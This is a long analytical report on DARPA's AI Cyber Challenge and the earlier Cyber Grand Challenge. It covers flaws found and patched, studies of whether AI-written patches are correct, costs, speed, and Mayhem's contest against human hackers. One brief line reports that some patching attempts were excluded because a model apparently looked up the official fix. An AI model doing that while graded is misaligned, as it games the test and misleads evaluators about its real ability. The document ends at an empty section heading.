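The systems lost points on shadowsocks-libev, a tool for getting around internet censorship, for a different reason. Its five flaws were all buffer overflows in the same long function, distinguished only by their line numbers. To avoid submitting the same flaw twice, the systems grouped similar crashes. Many grouped them by function and so treated the five flaws as one. Under the contest's rules, this was a worse mistake than submitting duplicates, because a duplicate proof didn't count against a system's accuracy, while a proof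 it never submitted could earn nothing.

Zhang and colleagues think engineers could fix all these problems, but only with expert knowledge and careful checking of individual projects. No team had tried giving that work to language-model agents. An agent could, for example, notice that a build had replaced the team's fuzzer and fix the problem.

The seven flaws that neither the systems nor plain fuzzing could trigger were harder. Two were in curl and belong to the same family as the null pointer dereference described above. Stenberg thought the mistakes were crude and easy to see. But an input had to pass through AES encryption and Base64 encoding to reach one of them, and reaching the other required a series of bit-level operations. A model has to get every step right and in order, because one error makes the whole input useless. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the model tools to check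 each step separately. Proofs are an incomplete measure of discovery for these two flaws, since a system could have recognized either mistake in the source code and still received no credit for a proof.

The other five were in Java. Much of the trouble came from a single harness for PDFBox, which extracted text from PDF files and could reach six planted flaws. Four of them made the program run for too long, and two made it use too much memory. A program that runs out of time leaves almost no evidence of where it was stuck, so the systems tended to mistake different timeout flaws for the same one. One flaw was also easy to trigger and blocked the way to two others, because the fuzzer ran into the same delay and had to start again each time it tried to explore further. A system could have got past this flaw by temporarily patching it and fuzzing the patched program. All seven systems could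 write patches, but none used them for this.

### Real flaws

The organizers made their changes to real software, so the systems could also find *zero-days*, real flaws that the maintainers did not yet know about. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java. The maintainers of systemd independently found and fixed one of the six C flaws at about the same time. The systems supplied patches for 11 of the 18, all in Java, including three for which they had no proof. In the semifinal, the systems had found only one zero-day.

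In a later analysis, Zhang and colleagues raised the total to 25 distinct flaws in ten projects. Ten of the flaws were in C code and 15 in Java, and nine of the 25 were in PDFBox. They found that the systems had patched 12 of the flaws. Every team had found at least one.

Few of the flaws on the list would obviously let an attacker take over a computer. Most of the Java flaws made a program run out of memory or stack space, which can knock a service offline. Of the ten in C, four were signed integer overflows and only two were buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark. A sanitizer error is a real mistake in the code, but its importance depends on whether an attacker can reach it and what happens if one does, which maintainers had to judge after the final.

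None of the 25 real flaws came from the delta scans without planted flaws. The change to curl in one of these scans ran to 51,469 lines, and it was probably the task that daniel.haxx.se lists with no vulnerabilities and describes as a possible trick question. The systems may have missed real flaws in these changes, or there may have been none that a harness could reach. Nobody can calculate a success rate from the 25 finds, because the organizers didn't know how many real flaws the 54 million lines of code contained, only how many they had planted.

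### Judging other tools' reports

Of the 13 static analysis reports that the systems had to judge, eight were true.

| System | Verdicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| BugBuster | 13 | 10 |
| Artiphishell | 13 | 9 |
| Atlantis | 8 | 6 |
| RoboDuck | 8 | 5 |
| FuzzingBrain | 7 | 7 |
| Buttercup | 1 | 1 |
| Lacrosse | 0 | 0 |

BugBuster and Artiphishell asked a language model about every report. BugBuster judged 10 of the 13 reports correctly and Artiphishell judged 9, while calling all 13 true would have got 8 right. With so few reports, either system's margin over that baseline could be luck.

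FuzzingBrain and Buttercup made no mistakes, but they gave a verdict only when they could confirm a report, which Buttercup did just once. A working proof didn't guarantee a correct verdict, because a system still had to decide whether its crash and the report concerned the same flaw. Atlantis wrongly matched its crashes to two of the false reports.

Real static analysis tools produce a much higher share of false alarms than the contest's five in 13. Stenberg suspected that the volume of other reports was the real obstacle for the teams, and recalled that the tool ZeroPath had recently sent the curl project more than 600 possible issues. If a judge erred as often as BugBuster, in three cases out of 13, and received false alarms at the rate RoboDuck got from Infer, it would approve about 230 false alarms and at most one real flaw in every 1,000 reports.

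## Did the 2025 patches fix the flaws?

The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge together patched 43 of the final's 63 synthetic vulnerabilities. That count is based on automatic tests, which can accept a patch that fixes only part of the flaw or breaks something else. Researchers later had two other agents write patches for the same 63 flaws and asked experts to read the ones that passed automatic checks. The experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's.

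The finalists patched 43 flaws, which is 80% of the 54 they found and 68% of all 63 planted. DARPA reported that they "patched 68% of the vulnerabilities identified," which read literally would mean only about 37 of the 54 they found. An editor's note on the same page states the figure correctly. The AIxCC awards ceremony slides had put the share at 61% because DARPA was still counting 70 planted flaws.

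DARPA gives a patch rate of 25% for the semifinal. This must also be a share of all the planted flaws, since no whole number out of the 22 flaws the systems found rounds to 25%. A quarter of the semifinal's 59 planted flaws is about 15, so the systems patched roughly 68% of the flaws they found, compared with 80% in the final. The number of patched flaws nearly tripled in the final mainly because the systems found many more flaws.

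### What the tests could not see

To score in the final, a patch had to build, stop every known proof of the flaw from causing a crash, and pass the project's functional tests. But the proofs cover only the routes to the flaw that somebody found. If attackers can reach a flaw through two functions, and every team's fuzzer reached it through the same one, a patch that guards only that function will pass and leave the other route open. Nobody in the contest could study a rival's patch to look for that other route.

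Functional tests cover only what a project's developers thought to check, so a patch can break a feature without failing any of them. The 2015 patches that made programs exit instead of crashing were a cruder example of this problem. A patch is called *semantically incorrect* if it passes the automatic tests but only partly fixes the flaw or changes the program's intended behavior.

### How many patches the judges accepted

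Zhang and colleagues report how many patches the judges counted for each system and what share were accurate. The number accepted can be calculated from those two figures.

| System | Patches counted | Accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Buttercup | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| Artiphishell | 11 | 11 | 100% |
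| BugBuster | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |

RoboDuck, from Theori, had one more accepted patch than Buttercup, from Trail of Bits, but submitted far more that failed to score. The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) also counted surplus patches as inaccurate, so a system that sent three good patches for one flaw could end up with an accuracy of 33%. The two-thirds of RoboDuck's patches that failed to score were therefore not necessarily all unsound. FuzzingBrain's inaccurate patches, like RoboDuck's, mostly came in bursts on one or two challenges, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that both systems generated patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates.

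Only the four systems with an accuracy of at least 75% calculated the smallest set of patches covering all their proofs, and only the three below 35% sometimes submitted patches without a proof. Because both differences divide the seven systems into the same two groups, the results can't show which mattered more.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that the more accurate systems tested each patch against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program, or had a language model criticize the patch. Atlantis used one proof while writing a patch, then tested the patch against all its known proofs before submitting it. But RoboDuck also tested its patches against all its proofs, so this testing was not enough by itself to make a system accurate.

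Artiphishell's perfect record is weak evidence because it covers only 11 patches. If its patches had been as reliable as Atlantis's, it would have had about a 14% chance of getting all 11 accepted. Artiphishell's strict filtering probably helped, but the system may also have patched easier flaws.

Bad patches also caused most of the errors in bundles. The judges rejected only eight of 99 bundles, seven because the patch didn't work and one because it linked the wrong findings.

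### An expert review

A contest system could fail to patch a flaw because it never found the flaw, ran out of disk space or crashed. To separate these problems from the difficulty of patching, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents a working proof of each of the 63 flaws, along with the sanitizer's report. One was Claude Code (August 21, 2025 version), Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Atlantis that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails.

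Both agents used the February 19, 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the contest teams also had access to. Its training data ended in October 2024, before the final's challenges existed, so it could not have memorized the answers. Each agent had three runs per flaw and could write up to three patches per run. The researchers checked automatically that each patch built, stopped the proof and passed the functional tests. Two experts then judged whether it was correct, which took about one person-week for each agent.

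| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed automatic checks | Correct on expert review | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (46%) |

According to the automatic checks alone, MultiRetrieval ranked first, with 90% of the flaws patched. By the experts' count, it patched only 49%, and Claude Code ranked first.

Together, the two agents correctly patched 36 flaws. The contest systems patched 16 that neither agent could, and missed nine that at least one agent could patch. Most of the nine misses probably had little to do with patching skill. For instance, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building the software took most of that time for one Wireshark flaw. MultiRetrieval patched the same flaw when run by itself.

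Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best contest systems were wrong less often than the two agents. Atlantis had an error rate of 16%, and Buttercup had one of 21%. Both systems tested their patches before submitting them, so a rejected patch had usually passed the system's own checks but failed the judges'. The comparison is biased toward the contest systems because their error rates come from automatic tests and the selection rule, and experts might have rejected some patches that those tests accepted.

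Some contest patches fixed flaws that their systems had not found. In shadowsocks-libev, three systems patched some of the five similar overflows for which they had no proof, in some cases because a patch written for one overflow corrected the whole pattern.

### How patches went wrong

Some patches suppressed only the symptom. Several flaws in PDFBox made the program loop forever, and a common patch put a fixed limit on how many times the loop could run. The proof then finishes in time and the patch passes, but the mistake that kept the loop from ending remains. The limit could also cut short the processing of a large but valid file.

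A patch can also be incomplete. Systemd and the photo metadata library libexif each had a shared memory-handling function that left behind a *dangling pointer*, a variable holding the address of memory the program has already released. The agents corrected the pointer in the code that had called the function when the program crashed. That stops the known crash, but other code that calls the function can still trigger the same bug. For each project, at least one contest system produced the correct patch, which changes the shared function.

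Other patches changed what the programs did. One flaw in Commons Compress involved symbolic links, small files that point to other files. The patch should only have checked that a link didn't lead outside the archive's folder, but it rewrote each relative link as an absolute one. A link to "images/logo.png" might become a link to "/home/ana/site/images/logo.png", which breaks if the user moves the folder. In the image library libavif, a patch that stopped a crash gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors.

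Finally, a patch could introduce a new bug. One patch for systemd stopped a crash by removing a call that freed memory, but the program then kept memory it no longer needed. A program that runs for months can eventually use up the computer's memory this way. In shadowsocks-libev, a patch added a "break" instruction that prevented part of the code for handling encoded text from ever running.

### The flaws that nobody patched

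Zhang and colleagues' counts leave 11 flaws that neither the contest systems nor the two agents patched correctly. They describe seven of these, all in Java:

- four infinite loops, three in PDFBox and one in Apache POI
- an integer overflow in PDFBox
- a text-matching pattern in POI that could take extremely long to run
- a disguised backdoor in POI that crashed the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs

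Patching agents usually start from the crash report, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. A timeout, or a crash of the virtual machine itself, gives the agents little information to start from.

The matching pattern was hard for a different reason. For example, the pattern (a+)+b matches one or more groups of a's followed by a b. Given 30 a's and no b, a simple matching program may try each of the more than 500 million ways to divide the a's into groups before it reports no match. To fix such a pattern, an agent has to work out the worst case and rewrite the pattern without changing what it matches. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving agents conventional tools built for this task.

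Atlantis, which had the most accepted patches, did no work on POI because of a bug, so the contest results alone would be weak evidence about the three POI flaws. But Claude Code and MultiRetrieval also failed to fix the seven flaws, even though they had working proofs for all of them.

### The same flaws with newer models

In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of the winning Team Atlanta at Georgia Tech tested ten combinations of coding agents and models on the 63 flaws. They used the latest versions as of February 2026, supplied a working proof for each flaw and allowed three attempts. They then read all 630 patches.

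The best combinations of model and agent software correctly patched about 45 flaws, or 71%, and the weakest about 36. All seven contest systems together had correctly patched 43, though they had to find the flaws themselves. The improvement over Claude Code's 33 in the earlier experiment may be understated, because that figure combined three runs and the new agents had only one. The choice of model made more difference than the choice of agent software.

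Among patches that passed the automatic checks, the share that were wrong still ranged from about 20% to 40%. Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches by type of error, and some had more than one type.

| Error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality changed or broken | 55 | A correct check followed by an early exit from the function, which skips later steps |
| Symptom patched instead of cause | 38 | A bigger buffer where the size calculation was wrong |
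| Check missing or too weak | 28 | A size limit that still allows huge requests for memory |
| Wrong function or data type | 15 | A length taken from the attacker's own network packet |
| Wrong security strategy | 15 | A list of allowed protocols for a Log4j2 feature that should be off entirely |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect patch |

The network packet example comes from Wireshark. A packet contains a stated length, which an attacker can set to any value. Wireshark has a function that returns this length. The flawed code relied on that length when handling memory, and many agents wrote patches that did the same.

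### Stricter tests

Three other studies in 2026 used different flaws and different ways of judging patches. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) tested agents' patches for 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. They ran each patch against the tests that the project's developers had added with the real fix. Xing had also been on the team behind BugBuster.

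One bug was in the programming language PHP, whose range() function produces a list of numbers between two limits. The call range(9.9, []) crashed because the second limit is an empty list, which the code treated as text. A defensive patch can check that both limits are text and report an error if either isn't. This stops the crash, but it also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept even though one limit is a number and the other is a number written as text. The patch passes PHP's older tests, and only the developers' new test detects the mistake.

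Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in the study, stopped the crash for about 90% of the bugs, but its patches passed the developers' tests for only about 61%.

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made it harder for agents to rely on the crash report by choosing past C and C++ flaws whose correct fix lay outside the functions listed in it. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that agents couldn't reuse a memorized patch. To succeed, a patch had to stop many variations of the original crash, produce the same output as a correct patch on harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests.

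The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97% of the 213 tasks but solved only 59%. Shen and colleagues also ran the top three contest systems with 2026 models. Atlantis solved 48%, Buttercup 43% and RoboDuck 30%, all behind general-purpose agents that used the same models. The researchers attribute this partly to designs that made up for the weaknesses of older models. For example, one agent in Atlantis could change only a single function. In almost a quarter of the tasks, Buttercup produced no patch because its search tool failed to find the relevant code. Buttercup stopped one overflow in the network library nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

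The lowest success rate comes from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a study known as FLAWED. The password manager company's security team describes the design in Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The team chose six serious flaws in well-known software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome. All became public between March and May 2026, too recently to be in the models' training data, and fixing each one required changes in several places. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made a combined 6,480 attempts, with varying instructions and sometimes wrong information about the flaw.

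After excluding 400 attempts in which a model seemed to look for the official fix, 1Password classified the rest:

- 26.0% fixed the flaw without doing harm
- 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaved
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with only correct information and fell to 15% with incorrect information. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, text from a user could reach a component that ran it as code. Both models often blocked certain characters, though the sound fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. 1Password puts the share of robust fixes at 17%.

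### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Flaws | Passed the basic checks | Judged correct | Basis of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, best agents | 63 from the contest | about 90% | about 71% | Expert review |
| Le and colleagues, newest model | 112 past bugs | about 90% | about 61% | Developers' tests |
| Shen and colleagues, best agent | 213 relocated past flaws | 97% | 59% | Many crashing inputs, output comparison, project tests |
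| 1Password, average of all attempts | 6 recent flaws | not comparable | 26% | Review by the two models |

The first three studies had fairly similar results. The best agents could stop nearly all the crashes they were shown, but between a fifth and two-fifths of the patches that did so were wrong. 1Password's success rate is much lower. The models' ability can't be the main reason, since Opus 4.8, one of the two models 1Password tested, solved 57% of the PatchBench tasks when run in Claude Code. Misleading information can't explain most of the gap either, since correct information raised the success rate only to 31%.

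The choice of flaws probably matters most. 1Password wanted flaws that needed changes in several places, whereas many of the contest's flaws needed one missing check. But six flaws is a small sample, and success rates varied widely among them. 1Password also averaged over every setup it tried, including some that gave the model only one attempt, while the other figures in the table are for the best or newest agents. It has acknowledged criticism that its limits on tools and cost may have held the agents back. The two models did most of the grading, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, so the 26% depends less on human judgment than Team Atlanta's figure does.

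The studies also differ on how fast patching is improving. Team Atlanta saw a large gain in about a year, while Le and colleagues found that newer models got much better at stopping crashes but only slightly better at passing developers' tests. One reason may be that a developers' test can require one particular behavior where several would be safe. An agent that never sees the test may be unable to determine which one the developers want, however capable its model is.

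A system that repairs a newly discovered flaw can't use most of these stricter tests, because they require an existing correct patch. Team Atlanta tried a method that doesn't need one. Several agents each wrote a patch for the same flaw, and another agent chose among the patches that passed the automatic checks, knowing only that some might still be wrong. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, the chosen patches were correct at least as often as the best single agent's patches, and usually more often. Adding more than three candidates did not reliably help.

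## How fast and how cheap were the automated defenders?

The first patches of the 2016 final were running about 17 minutes after the game began. In 2025, the seven finalists took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, according to DARPA. Together they spent about $359,000, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. DARPA's much lower figure of $152 per task depends on an unusually broad meaning of "task". Organizations commonly take weeks to fix a known flaw, so writing patches faster removes only a small part of the delay.

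### Minutes in 2016

According to Team Shellphish, an exploit submitted in one round of the 2016 final ran in the next, but a patch took two rounds because the program first spent a round offline. Rounds lasted 5.8 minutes on average, based on start and end times published by Lunge Technology, so a patch for a new program could not be running until about 12 minutes after the program's release. DARPA (2016) had challenged the machines to find and patch flaws "within seconds", but the game could not reward that speed.

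The game opened in round 0 with ten programs, which Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* lists by code name. Mayhem, Mechanical Phish and Crspy all exploited one of them, CROMU_00055, in round 2, so they had submitted working exploits within about 12 minutes of receiving the program. Rubeus was faster with CROMU_00064. Lunge Technology records the first successful exploit of that program in round 2 as well, but the program was not among the opening ten or the round 2 releases, so it must have arrived in round 1. That gave Rubeus about six minutes at most to find the flaw and build the exploit. Jima submitted an exploit for another program in the first round, but Lunge Technology's *CROMU 00097* page shows that it failed.

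Five systems had programs offline for patching in round 2, so their first patches were running from round 3, about 17 minutes after release. *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) lists a low score for Mechanical Phish in round 2, which is consistent with the nine programs it replaced being offline. According to Lunge Technology, Rubeus, Crspy and Xandra were equally fast on a program released in round 2.

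DARPA manager Mike Walker, quoted in Nextgov's *Highlights from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), said machines had patched many flaws "within minutes". But a system could harden a program without finding a flaw in it. Mechanical Phish's nine patches covered every opening program except CROMU_00055, the one it had exploited. The 17 minutes therefore does not measure how long a machine took to understand and repair a flaw.

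Exploits are better evidence of speed, though only for the 20 programs that the machines exploited. Some exploits took longer than the first few. Lunge Technology records Mayhem's first exploit of CROMU_00096 in round 9. Judging by the number of programs in play, that program was introduced in round 1 or 3, about 35 to 46 minutes earlier. In a message that Auto (2017) quoted on a security mailing list, Chris Eagle noted that most of the flaws the machines found were stack overflows, like the name-buffer example. He counted only one legitimate exploit that corrupted the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs.

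The machines could also respond to each other quickly. Wiens (2017), in *DARPA CGC Recap*, describes an exchange in which one system exploited a stack overflow and its rival submitted a hardened program in the minimum time. The attacker then changed its exploit to get around the hardening, and the defender blocked the new version with a network filter. Because of the contest's delays, the defender needed at least four rounds, or about 23 minutes, to get from the first successful attack to the filter. Wiens cautions that nobody knows why the two systems acted this way, and that some teams could not explain even their own systems' moves.

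### What the 45 minutes measures

DARPA reported that the 2025 finalists submitted patches "in an average of 45 minutes", and Carney said the semifinal average was two hours. Neither said when the timing began.

The scores allow a rough check of DARPA's 45-minute figure, because a patch's value fell steadily from 6 points at the start of a challenge to 3 at the deadline. Before accuracy penalties, the seven systems earned 534 points for 99 accepted patches, or about 5.4 points each. A patch worth 5.4 points arrived after 20% of the time allowed, which is 72 minutes in a six-hour delta scan and 144 minutes in a 12-hour full scan. The average accepted patch therefore arrived at least 72 minutes after its challenge opened, so DARPA must have measured from a later point, such as the discovery of the flaw, or counted different patches, such as the fastest one for each flaw.

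Valid proofs also arrived after about 20% of the time on average, by the same arithmetic. This suggests the systems spent much of the time before a patch looking for flaws, though the comparison is loose because they patched only some of the flaws they proved.

FuzzingBrain won an award for scoring less than five minutes into a challenge, and Trail of Bits says that Buttercup did too. Four systems deliberately held some patches back for 45 minutes or more. On average, Artiphishell's accepted patches arrived after 35% of the time had passed, compared with 16% for Atlantis, which didn't wait. Averages that include delayed patches therefore partly reflect the teams' strategy as well as their systems' speed.

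Slow builds caused unintended delays. Zhang and colleagues report build times from 16 to 492 seconds, the longest for Wireshark. A patching agent has to rebuild the program after every attempt, so at 492 seconds per build, Atlantis's limit of 30 minutes per flaw allowed only three complete builds. Atlantis therefore missed a Wireshark flaw that one of its agents could patch.

Atlantis's average excludes that flaw, and the overall average excludes the 20 planted flaws that no system patched. A system that patched only the easiest flaw in each project would therefore have an excellent average time.

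DARPA's 45-minute average for submitting a patch also excludes human review. Zhang and colleagues' experts spent a person-week on review for each of the two simpler agents, or 42 to 45 minutes per flaw, assuming a 40-hour week. They already had a working proof, a crash report and test results for each flaw. After review, a maintainer would still have to release the corrected version, and users would have to install it.

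### Where the money went

Carney put total spending in the scored round at $359,000. Of that, $82,000 paid for 1.9 million language-model queries, about four cents each, and nearly all the rest paid for cloud computing. The team figures in Zhang and colleagues' study add up to slightly less, about $355,500. The costs per flaw and per patch in the table are each system's total spending divided by the number of flaws it proved or patches it had accepted.

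| System | Cloud | Models | Total | Per point | Per flaw proved | Per accepted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | $263 | $2,400 | $3,300 |
| Buttercup | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | $181 | $1,400 | $2,100 |
| RoboDuck | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | $151 | $900 | $1,600 |
| FuzzingBrain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | $490 | $2,700 | $5,400 |
| Artiphishell | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | $425 | $2,100 | $5,300 |
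| BugBuster | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | $379 | $1,000 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | $810 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

Theori got the most for its money on all three measures. BugBuster found flaws almost as cheaply as Theori's RoboDuck and spent only 3% of its money on models. However, its submission bug left it with three accepted patches. Atlantis spent $63,700 more than Buttercup and scored 173 points more, so each extra point cost about $367, twice Buttercup's average cost per point. The extra spending was worthwhile for Team Atlanta because another $1 million in prize money was at stake.

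The teams had little reason to economize, because spending within the budget didn't affect their scores. Except for RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, model spending closely matched final rank, which Trail of Bits cites as evidence that language models are "money well-spent". Spending more on models may have raised the scores, but outages make the match hard to interpret, because systems that ran for longer had more time both to buy model queries and to score points.

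### The cost of a distinct flaw

Several systems often found the same flaw, so adding up their individual results would count it several times. Dividing the full $359,000 by the distinct planted flaws gives a pooled cost:

- $359,000 ÷ 54 flaws found = about $6,600 each
- $359,000 ÷ 43 flaws patched = about $8,300 each

The second figure already includes the cost of finding the flaws, so the two should not be added together. Both overstate the cost per flaw, because the same money also paid for finding and patching real flaws. Including the 25 real flaws found and 12 patched in Zhang and colleagues' later count lowers the costs to about $4,500 per flaw found and $6,500 per flaw patched.

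Running a single system would cost much less per flaw but find fewer flaws. RoboDuck proved 34 flaws at about $900 each. The pooled price covers seven systems, which together found more flaws but duplicated a lot of work.

None of these figures includes wages. DARPA gave the seven finalists $14 million in total to prepare for the final, 39 times what they spent running the systems in the scored round. Future users don't have to pay for that development again because the teams released their code, but they need people to install and maintain it. Zhang and colleagues consider the systems' size and dependence on large cloud clusters a barrier for individual developers and small teams.

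The researchers' experiments were far cheaper. Their plain fuzzing took 8,906 processor-hours across three runs and triggered 34 flaws. Team Atlanta had planned for roughly 3,000 processor cores per delta scan, enough to use that much processor time in about three hours. In the patching experiment, model fees were $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, or about $4 and $7 for each flaw correctly patched. But the researchers ran the fuzzers on harnesses known to reach a flaw and gave the agents proofs, while the contest systems had to search everything. Once a system has a proof, generating a patch costs little, and a week of expert review costs far more than the model fees.

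### What counted as a task

DARPA reported an average cost of $152 "per competition task", less than one-fortieth of the pooled cost of finding a flaw. DARPA's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) uses "task" to mean a challenge sent to a system, as does lkmidas (2025), who took part in the contest. But seven systems with 48 scored challenges each make 336 such tasks, at an average cost of nearly $1,070.

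On Carney's slide, the $152 is instead the cost per "task success", meaning a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle. A system that proved a flaw, patched it and linked the two in a bundle would have three successes for one flaw.

Even this doesn't fully explain the $152 figure. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues list only about 590 counted submissions after removing duplicates. About 430 of those were correct, which would make the cost roughly $830 per success. DARPA probably included duplicates. Lacrosse, which was malfunctioning, proved a single flaw more than 1,200 times, and those proofs would account for half of the 2,360. If DARPA counted them, they considerably lowered the reported cost per success.

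### Comparisons with human work

DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A bounty is a price that depends on how much damage the flaw could do and what the company is willing to pay. It usually covers a report without a patch, and it doesn't reflect how long the finder worked or how many other people searched and earned nothing. The $152 is an operating cost, mostly for planted flaws, many of them in short code changes that the systems were directed to examine. The pooled $6,600 per flaw found is a fairer comparison, and it falls well within the range of bounties.

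Brumley (2018) makes an older comparison with the same problem. It reports that Mayhem's run over the programs in Debian cost 28 cents per new bug and $21 per exploit, while a hacker called Loki made $145,000 from three working exploits. But Loki's earnings reflect what a buyer or sponsor would pay for those particular exploits, whereas Mayhem's costs cover whichever programs happened to be easy to break.

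Estimates of working time are more useful. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*, a trade magazine article, puts the engineering effort per vulnerability at 6 to 40 hours. The 45-minute average is much shorter than the low end of that range, but it excludes the review a careful engineer would do as part of the job.

### The delay after the patch

The same article reports that attackers exploit flaws in about five days on average. Critical flaws in web applications take a median of 35 days to fix, and flaws on internet-facing machines about 61 days. The average time to fix across all vulnerabilities is 252 days.

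If writing a fix takes the full 40 hours, or one working week, a system that wrote it instantly would shorten a 35-day repair to 28 days, which is still more than five times the five days attackers need. A 252-day repair would still take 245 days. These calculations are only illustrative, because the figures are secondhand and cover different groups of flaws. The five-day figure may also be out of date, since Zhang and colleagues describe a jump in early 2026 in language models' ability to find flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

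The main limit is therefore the time people take to check, release and install a fix. The real flaws from the 2025 final went through this slower process. The organizers privately sent each maintainer the proofs and advice on a fix, and kept the details secret until a fix was out or a standard 90 days had passed. Disclosure began shortly after the August 2025 final and was still under way when Zhang and colleagues wrote about it in 2026.

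Some organizations never have a patch to review because they haven't given permission to use the technology. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that getting permission had been "the biggest limitation" and that fewer than five critical infrastructure operators had signed agreements for the company to look for flaws.

The 2016 machines avoided these delays because the organizers installed whatever they submitted, including the Mechanical Phish patches that broke programs. A company that installed the 2025 systems' patches without review would save weeks but take a similar risk.

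## What could human teams or adaptive opponents exploit?

Mayhem, the 2016 winner, is the only winning system from these contests that has competed against people. It entered the human contest at DEF CON the next day and finished last of 15 teams, though technical faults explain an unknown part of the gap between it and the human teams. Nobody attacked the 2025 systems. An opponent who studied them could look for flaws that cause no crash and for patches that leave another way to attack, or could write code that overloads or misleads the system reading it.

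### Mayhem against human hackers

DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest lasted three days. Its organizer, LegitBS, used DARPA's toy operating system and closely copied the format of the Cyber Grand Challenge so that the machine that won it could take part. Brumley gives the final scores, some of which follow.

| Place | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 |
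| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 |
| 14 | Samurai | 73,368 |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 |

Mayhem scored 63% of the winner's total and finished 1,321 points behind the team above it. That percentage probably overstates its performance, because under the Cyber Grand Challenge's scoring, a machine that did nothing would have earned about 95% of the winner's points. The ranking is more informative, and Mayhem ranked ahead of some of the human teams for two of the three days.

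In Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, an episode of ForAllSecure's podcast, Mayhem's makers describe what went wrong. DARPA worried that details of its contest equipment would leak, so LegitBS had to write a separate version that was supposed to behave identically. LegitBS had little chance to test it, and the new version swapped the sender and receiver in the network recordings it gave the teams. If PPP attacked Mayhem, the recording showed Mayhem attacking PPP. The human players noticed and reversed the labels, but Mayhem had no check for an error in the game itself.

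This mattered because many teams get their exploits by studying other teams' attacks. LegitBS had relaxed the rules to let people work on Mayhem, and Alex Rebert, who led its team, spent a night fixing the problem. Mayhem then found a few more crashes. Its final score therefore reflects both some human help and faults that people could have fixed sooner in an ordinary contest. A teammate who had worked on both Mayhem and PPP said he still didn't know how well Mayhem would have done on equal terms.

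The choice of programs also favored people. The 2016 final used 82 programs, which PPP's captain remembered as mostly easy to medium in difficulty. The human contest had about a dozen at most, all very hard. The ability to work on many programs at once helps a machine little when there are so few. Communications of the ACM reported that the result did not surprise Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge. He compared the machines to the chess programs that played their first all-machine tournament in 1970, decades before one could beat a world champion.

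### What people and machines each did better

Brumley, who ran ForAllSecure and also mentored PPP, credits people with abstraction, intuition and creativity, and machines with precision, brute force and scale. People could guess that a tricky piece of code deserved attention. They could also invent new kinds of attack, while Mayhem searched only for the kinds its programmers had given it.

One of Mayhem's exploits shows why it helps to track a program's data precisely. PPP had found a flaw that let an attacker write a single zero byte just outside a buffer. The team could use it to crash the program, but using it to take control of the processor seemed like too much trouble. The hacker George Hotz was still working on an exploit when Mayhem used one against his team. Mayhem's exploit changed one byte of a stored address, which made the program restore the wrong values to its variables. Those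 wrong values gave Mayhem a second way to attack the program. Tracking them all by hand is slow and error-prone, but it is routine for a symbolic execution tool.

Mayhem's patches also impressed its opponents. All the teams could see one another's patched programs, and PPP and others installed copies of Mayhem's. Teams were normally wary of copying because a rival might have hidden a backdoor in the patch, but PPP's members knew how Mayhem worked and knew that its patches had none.

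Shellphish, the only team to qualify for both events, combined human players with a machine. The machine, Mechanical Phish, recorded how the team's human members used a program and gave those inputs to its fuzzer. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, the machine found more than half of the flaws the combined team identified, building on human input that took it deep into the programs. The team came tenth, five places above Mayhem, but nobody measured how its human members would have done alone, so the ranking doesn't show how much the machine added.

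### AI systems against human teams since 2025

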